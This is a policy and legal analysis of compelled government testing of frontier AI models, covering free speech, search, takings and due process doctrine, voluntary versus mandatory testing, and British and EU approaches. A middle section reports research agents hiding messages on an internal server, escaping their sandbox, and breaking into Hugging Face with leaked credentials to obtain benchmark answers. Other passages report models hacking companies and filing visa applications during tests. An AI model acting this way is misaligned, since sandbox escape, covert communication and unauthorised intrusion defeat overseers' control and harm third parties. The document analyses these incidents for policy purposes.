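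The most useful part of *Stolfi* for a testing law is its distinction between reporting to the government and speaking to the public. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, applies strict scrutiny to a required report to the government only if the report must include a political or ideological statement, and a copy of a model's weights is hardly such a statement. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech and should fail strict scrutiny. His view would threaten a duty to justify a model's risks more than a duty to hand over the model.

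Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data covering 12 listed topics. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he classed the requirement as a duty to inform the public, which generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the speech probably was commercial because the summaries help customers compare products.

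Bernal's ruling was far from a clear victory for the state. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI could win under intermediate scrutiny with more evidence. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that the choice between levels of scrutiny can decide such a case. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

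In this respect, secret testing is easier to defend than public transparency. The public reports required by the FRONTIER Act are more vulnerable to challenge than the delivery of model weights to the NSA under S. 5061, particularly where a company must give opinions on controversial risks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required online businesses to write reports for the state assessing whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

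Testing could also raise a free speech problem, because officials may forbid a company to discuss what the testers found. In *Twitter v. Garland*, the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department censor a draft report on how many national-security demands Twitter had received in half of 2013. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling a new low in deference to official secrecy. The ruling would help the government keep classified test results secret, but it gives less support for stopping a company from discussing faults that its own engineers found without government help.

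### Whether a demand for weights is a lawful search

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, and inspectors normally need a warrant or the owner's consent. The Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The justices upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

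1. the government has a substantial interest in regulating the business;
2. inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work;
3. the law limits inspectors' discretion and tells owners what to expect, so that it does the job of a warrant.

Government lawyers would argue that AI is at least as dangerous as the scrap-car business. They could also cite *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 case about mines, in which the Supreme Court said that a new and hazardous industry, such as nuclear power, can be subject to warrantless inspections without a long history of regulation.

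*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is a serious obstacle. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and owners who refused could be jailed. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance 5–4 because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. The majority said its past cases had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI has no comparable set of federal rules. *Burger*'s second condition would also be hard to meet. Junkyard inspections depend on surprise, but a developer gives the NSA weeks of notice, during which a judge could hear an objection.

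The government could avoid relying on the exception by describing the demand as a condition of sale. Drugmakers must send trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, and nobody expects the agency to get a warrant first. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to report large domestic cash transactions. A company would answer that a report describes its business, whereas the weights are the product itself.

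The safest way to make a company hand over a model for testing is by administrative subpoena, a written demand that the company can contest in court before it pays a penalty. Judges generally enforce a subpoena if it is relevant to a lawful purpose, specific and not unreasonably burdensome. A demand for one model's weights should meet that standard, since the company knows exactly what to copy. S. 2938's demand for all "materials and information necessary" to the program is more vulnerable to challenge, because it could include training data full of private conversations.

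Neither bill expressly provides for review before compliance. A company could sue before its planned release, and the government would argue that this satisfies *Patel*. But the company would have to keep the model off the market while the case is pending or risk fines of at least $100,000 or $1 million a day, depending on the bill. Since *Ex parte Young* in 1908, the Supreme Court has held that penalties may not be so heavy that nobody dares to challenge a law.

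An approval requirement adds little to the Fourth Amendment problem, because a company applying for permission would supply the same material as under a testing requirement. Extending either requirement to models used only inside a company would be a larger change, because inspectors might then want to enter offices and data centers. Those searches would be easier to defend in court with a warrant. No court is known to have decided how the Fourth Amendment applies to a demand for model weights.

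### Whether the government must pay for trade secrets

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main authority. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they could sell their products. The agency could publish some of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that compensation depended on what the law had promised when a company submitted them:

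| When the company submitted data | What the law promised | Whether use or disclosure could be a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No firm promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for marked trade secrets, and limits on use for competitors | Yes, if the agency broke the promise |
| From October 1, 1978 | Openly stated terms allowing some use and disclosure | No, within those terms |

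Under *Monsanto*, the main risk comes from what an agency does with a secret after receiving it. An NSA employee who tests a model in a secure room leaves its commercial value intact, but a leak or a competitor's access could destroy much of that value. Warner's test-bed might let a rival developer examine the model because the rival also supplies software to banks. That would resemble the EPA's use of one company's data to help another, and it is the part of S. 5061 most likely to produce a large claim.

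The third row of the table implies that a bill without limits on use could cost the government less than a bill with strong ones, because a law that promises companies nothing gives them little ground to expect secrecy. But a court might not let Congress take so much in return for permission to sell. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make farmers surrender part of their raisin crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by contrasting raisins, a healthy snack, with dangerous pesticides. The outcome could therefore depend heavily on whether a judge saw a given model as a dangerous product, like a pesticide.

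In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients in each brand of cigarettes. A company can therefore be protected against the government publishing its recipe, even when the product is dangerous.

A developer might also argue that copying its weights is a physical taking, which requires compensation whatever the government's reason. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organizers onto farms was a physical taking, but said that reasonable health and safety inspections generally are not. The *Stolfi* judges declined to treat the disclosure of trade secrets as an automatic taking and instead applied the factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. None favored the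 drug companies. By late 2023, the companies had claimed secrecy for more than 10,500 items, but Oregon had not disclosed any of them.

The drug companies' association appealed, asking the Supreme Court whether businesses in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets are protected (PhRMA, 2026). The two sides were still exchanging arguments in June (PhRMA, *Reply Brief for the Petitioner*, 2026). Under such a rule, AI developers would have a better claim than drugmakers, at least until Congress had regulated them for some years. They would still have to identify their secrets. Bernal rejected xAI's property claim at an early stage because the company made only general claims and did not say what was unusual about its own datasets, but a set of weights is much easier to identify.

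A company that wins a takings claim usually receives compensation, and the program continues. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court would not block the pesticide law because companies could sue the government for compensation afterwards. A takings claim is therefore unlikely to stop an access requirement, though it could make a careless one expensive for the government.

Whether the government must compensate a developer when it refuses approval is a separate question, because the developer keeps its weights but cannot sell the product. The Supreme Court said in 1992 that owners of commercial personal property should expect that new regulations might make it worthless. A developer would therefore struggle to win compensation for a refusal based on real danger.

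### Findings that a company may not see

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away its property or liberty. Judges decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. Under an access requirement, the secret findings would not take anything away from a company, so it would mostly be entitled to contest whether the law covered its model and how large a fine it owed. A published warning could hurt sales, but the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process protection.

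Under an approval requirement, secret findings could keep a product worth billions off the market. The leading case is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington in 2014. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the US Navy. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The judges held that the government should have told Ralls the reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but they did not require the government to disclose classified evidence.

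Those rights might do little to help an AI developer. If the main evidence is a model's answer about nuclear weapon design, the unclassified file might contain only the name of the test and the word "failed". The developer could not show that the testers had used a poor scoring scheme or misunderstood a harmless answer. The government would reply that publishing the answer could cause the disaster the government wants to prevent.

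The government can make the use of secret evidence less unfair by, for example, providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit faulted the Treasury for not doing enough of this when it froze an Islamic charity's assets. A judge can also read the evidence alone, but may be a poor substitute for an expert who knows the model. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court upheld the law without relying on the government's classified filings, which suggests that officials do best when they can justify a restriction in public.

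The Anthropic ruling strengthens a developer's claim to a hearing before the government acts. The district court found a serious risk of error and no urgency that excused the Pentagon from giving the company a chance to respond. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause a separate designation, weighing the government's wartime needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk reported. That decision concerned temporary relief, but it shows that judges can weigh the same dispute differently.

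Mark and Scher consider the due process concerns about approval rules negligible, although they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. Their view is plausible for a public process like the one for new drugs, but they understate the difficulty of classified testing. In an emergency, officials can act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards, as the Supreme Court has allowed for dangerous foods and medicines, but that exception would not cover every refusal to approve a model.

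### Whether a definition based on ability gives fair notice

A law violates due process if it is so vague that people cannot tell what it requires, or that officials can enforce it however they like. The main threshold in S. 2938 should easily pass this test, because a company can calculate whether training exceeded 10^26 operations. S. 5061 is harder to defend, because it does not define a "high" level of performance and makes no exception for honest mistakes.

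The government would have two good replies to a vagueness challenge. In 1982 the Supreme Court said that business regulations can be less precise than criminal laws, because companies can study them in advance and ask officials for clarification. Bernal rejected xAI's vagueness argument for the time being because he found that a list of required topics clarified the phrase "high-level summary". S. 5061 has no comparable list, but the Risk Board's evaluations could supply one.

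The duty might begin before the Board has finished its criteria, and a company fined in that period would have a strong case that it lacked fair notice. If a judge also decided that the law burdened speech, the law would have to meet a stricter standard of clarity. Secret criteria would be worse, because developers cannot comply with a threshold they don't know. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still give fair notice by telling each developer in writing, before any duty begins, that its model is covered.

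No court is known to have ruled on a definition based on what an AI model can do.

### Drafting choices that would make a law safer

| Drafting choice | Objection it addresses | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Set a short deadline, after which release is lawful unless the agency sues and proves its case | Prior restraint | *Freedman* requires this of film censors. No known ruling on weights |
| Require delivery of existing materials to an agency, without a public statement or opinion | Compelled speech | *Stolfi* helps the government in the West. No known ruling on weights |
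| Make officials give written reasons tied to listed dangers | Retaliation | Retaliation is illegal, but the Anthropic ruling could change on appeal |
| Let a company take a demand to a judge before fines start | Unreasonable search | *Patel* requires an opportunity for review of hotel records. No known ruling on weights |
| Limit use to testing, keep competitors out, set a deletion date and preserve claims for compensation | Taking of property | *Monsanto* covers data submitted to an agency. No known ruling on weights |
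| Provide the unclassified evidence and a summary of the rest, and let cleared lawyers and experts see the secret file | Unfair procedure | *Ralls* requires only the unclassified evidence. No known ruling on AI test results |
| Start the duty after published criteria or individual notice, and excuse good-faith mistakes | Vagueness | Fair notice is required, but no known ruling applies it to AI abilities |

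Congress should also put access and approval in separate sections and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. In the Oregon drug case, the companies argued against only one paragraph of the reporting section, but the trial judge struck down the whole section because the state had not asked in time to save the rest. The state won on appeal 18 months later. If a testing program lost its access power for that long because of a flaw in its approval power, it would miss several generations of models.

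## Would compulsion produce better testing than agreement?

Compulsion would probably give agencies access to more models, and more reliably, but it would do much less to improve the tests themselves. Good tests need skilled testers, enough time and help from the developer's engineers, and a law can guarantee only part of that. The best-documented AI accident of 2026 shows a limit of pre-deployment testing, whether voluntary or compulsory. It happened while OpenAI was running its own tests, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

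### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. It ran them in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents could still install software through an internal server called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found they could leave files for one another on the server and used it as a message board. On May 26, one of them got the server to contact the internet on its behalf.

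An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled an outage on the server in early July did not realize that agents were using it to communicate. Engineers rebuilt the server and restarted the cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had found another way out.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. On July 10, one found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next few days, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and took some private data.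 Most of these agents already had the hidden code but wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had got it.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on July 21. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

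### Whether government testers would have caught it

Compulsion would probably not produce better testing than agreement under any rule that starts with a model's release, as Warner's S. 5061 and Executive Order 14409 do. Even a mandatory examination before a company's own staff used the models might have come too late, because the agents started leaving messages during training.

The government was testing a related model at the time. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners for about two weeks before its general release on July 9, while CAISI ran extra safety tests. Within days of that release, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the series, repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data into a public dataset. CAISI has not published its findings, so it may have seen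 signs of trouble, but if it did, they did not prevent the break-in.

Testers would also have needed the right version of the model. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Suppose a model attacks infrastructure in 2 percent of runs without those protections and 0.02 percent with them. A tester who did 200 runs would have a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one attack without the protections, but only a 4 percent chance with them.

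Monitoring would have been more useful than an examination. OpenAI already had a system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Congress could require companies to run such monitoring and promptly report any misconduct it detects to an agency. A report in late May would have given officials about six weeks' notice. But a company can report only the problems its staff recognize as serious, and OpenAI's managers did not recognize this one.

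Tests can cause accidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said in October that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, which prompted the White House task force's first action. Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in its test runs. A law that added testers would also need to set safety rules for them.

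### What agreement leaves to the company

Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whether to take part, which version of a model to provide and when. The largest developers have mostly cooperated so far. After the GPT-5.6 tests, a White House official said the administration had not given OpenAI formal approval, since "no such permission is required or granted".

Cooperation is most likely to break down when the government and a developer disagree about a danger. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request that month to withdraw Fable 5, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawal. The government then imposed export controls. A law requiring developers to give the government access for testing would not have settled the dispute, because the government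 had already helped test the model. Settling it would have required a law that made release conditional on government approval or let the government suspend a model already on sale.

Competition gives companies a reason to limit testers' access. A developer that gives testers a month can lose customers to a rival that gives them a week. A law that made every developer wait equally long would remove this disadvantage for careful companies. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that foreign rivals would not have to wait, and that agencies can shorten the delay by testing while the company is still finishing its own checks. Neither reply addresses the possibility that an American rival refuses testing outright. None of the largest developers is publicly known to have refused, so compulsion would mainly guard against a future refusal.

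A statute could also be more predictable than the present arrangement. White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic's models could return only if the company guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said that might be impossible. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the review framework published. Congress would have to publish a law, but the law could still be unclear, as the vague definitions in S. 5061 show.

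### What compulsion cannot easily supply

The best results so far have come from close cooperation. In 2025, CAISI's testers demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time against an OpenAI product, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). British testers met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week while trying to get past the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them specially configured models and information that outside attackers would not have.

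A company acting under protest could deliver the weights on time but answer testers' questions slowly. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to provide engineers, documents and a version of the model with fewer safeguards, none of which S. 5061 clearly requires. But a law cannot easily make a company volunteer information that testers do not know to ask for. Companies would still have reasons to cooperate, because they want to know about flaws in their models and expect to deal with the same officials again.

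Fixed deadlines may encourage shallow tests. The British work began in May 2025 and covered two products that OpenAI released that July and August. It therefore ran for at least two months, compared with the 21 days in S. 5061. If officials knew they would get exactly three weeks with every model, they might favor automated questions that they could reliably finish in time. The voluntary arrangement has a similar defect, since the testing period requested under the executive order is at most 30 days. A statute could make its testing period a minimum and give officials the right to keep testing after release.

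Collecting weights in one agency creates a tempting target. If each of ten developers had a 1 percent chance per year of losing its model to spies, spies would steal one model every ten years on average. If an agency with the same 1 percent risk also held copies of all ten, the expected number of thefts would double. There would also be a 1 percent chance each year of losing all ten at once, a risk that is practically zero when the models are kept apart. Testing on secure computers that the developer controls would avoid much of this, as would deleting each copy promptly. However, companies are not always better at protecting their models. In July, OpenAI's agents got full administrator control of one of its research clusters.

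American testing requirements would also miss many foreign models with downloadable weights, at least until their release. Amodei favors mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged the administration to preserve access to open-weight models. These models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face contained the July attack with the help of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The lack of coverage abroad weakens the case for long delays to American releases. It weakens the case for a short examination much less, because the government could learn from one what foreign models may be able to do a few months later.

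### What the White House, companies and campaigners want

The White House prefers voluntary commitments. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump said when he announced the September accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the six companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The dates make it easier to spot a company that does nothing, but they don't help identify one that hires an auditor and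 gives it little to examine.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) proposes that the law require large developers to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. These duties would apply to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

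The framework's most useful idea is to make inadequate access itself a violation. If an evaluator did not get enough time or access for a sound test, the government could seek a fine or a ban on further releases. This goes well beyond the duty in S. 5061 to hand over a model for 21 days. Anthropic also suggests that agencies could assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies could not choose a lenient one. It concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", which is a serious problem for a requirement due to start within six months.

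Two details might disappoint supporters of classified testing. To prevent abuse, Anthropic offers the option of barring the government from acting on its own risk assessment. A secret NSA finding might then not be enough to stop a release unless the law also made the NSA an official evaluator. Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident also covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would have to qualify some other way, perhaps as deception of the developer, and the company would have 15 days to report it.

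Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds partly answer this charge because they would exempt most startups, but they would still cover a fast-growing rival that spent $1 billion a year on research before it had many customers.

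Google's leaders favor an industry-funded regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. A contributor to Lawfare proposed an AI version in April, Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made his own case for it in July. Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review models, and the regulator would develop tests with government agencies and the national laboratories, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk praised it.

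An industry-funded testing body could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power than CAISI can afford, but its testers might be reluctant to upset the companies that fund them. Companies could be required to join, as most American brokers who deal with the public are required to join FINRA. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that a private body under loose government supervision would exercise public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision would bring back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

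On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", and called for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". By covering internal use, their proposal addresses the summer's accidents better than most of the bills do. They did not say who should conduct the audits or whether auditors should have access to government secrets, so a bill could meet their requests without giving the NSA or the Energy Department any role.

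The Federation of American Scientists proposes improving the voluntary system without replacing it. Outside assessors would check the classified tests, and government agencies would keep the final decision, much as they do for cloud services in federal use. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models. These changes would make the tests more credible whether or not Congress made testing compulsory, but they would not help with a company that declined to take part.

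### Britain's agreements and Europe's duties

Britain relies on agreement. Its AI Security Institute cannot demand access to a model, yet it had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, and its access to OpenAI's systems went well beyond what an ordinary customer gets. It has a much larger budget than CAISI and a reputation for finding flaws that developers want to fix. This approach showed its weakness in August 2025, when 60 lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full details of its testing. No British law required the company to provide more.

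Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models sold there to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to give it access to a model for evaluation.

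Under this system, the developer does most of the testing itself and does not need approval before releasing a model. The Commission's power to evaluate a model is mainly for when a company's information is inadequate or independent scientists have raised an alarm. The Commission is not known to have used that power against an unwilling frontier developer. It has no nuclear weapons laboratory or signals intelligence agency of its own, so it could not easily run the kind of classified test that American officials have in mind.

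Britain has no legal power over developers, yet it has produced more visible test results than the European Union, which has a great deal. This is some evidence that expertise matters more than compulsion, but the comparison is unfair because Britain started testing in 2023, whereas the European Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old. The EU's advantage is that its law applies even to companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the AI Act, but the act still binds it.
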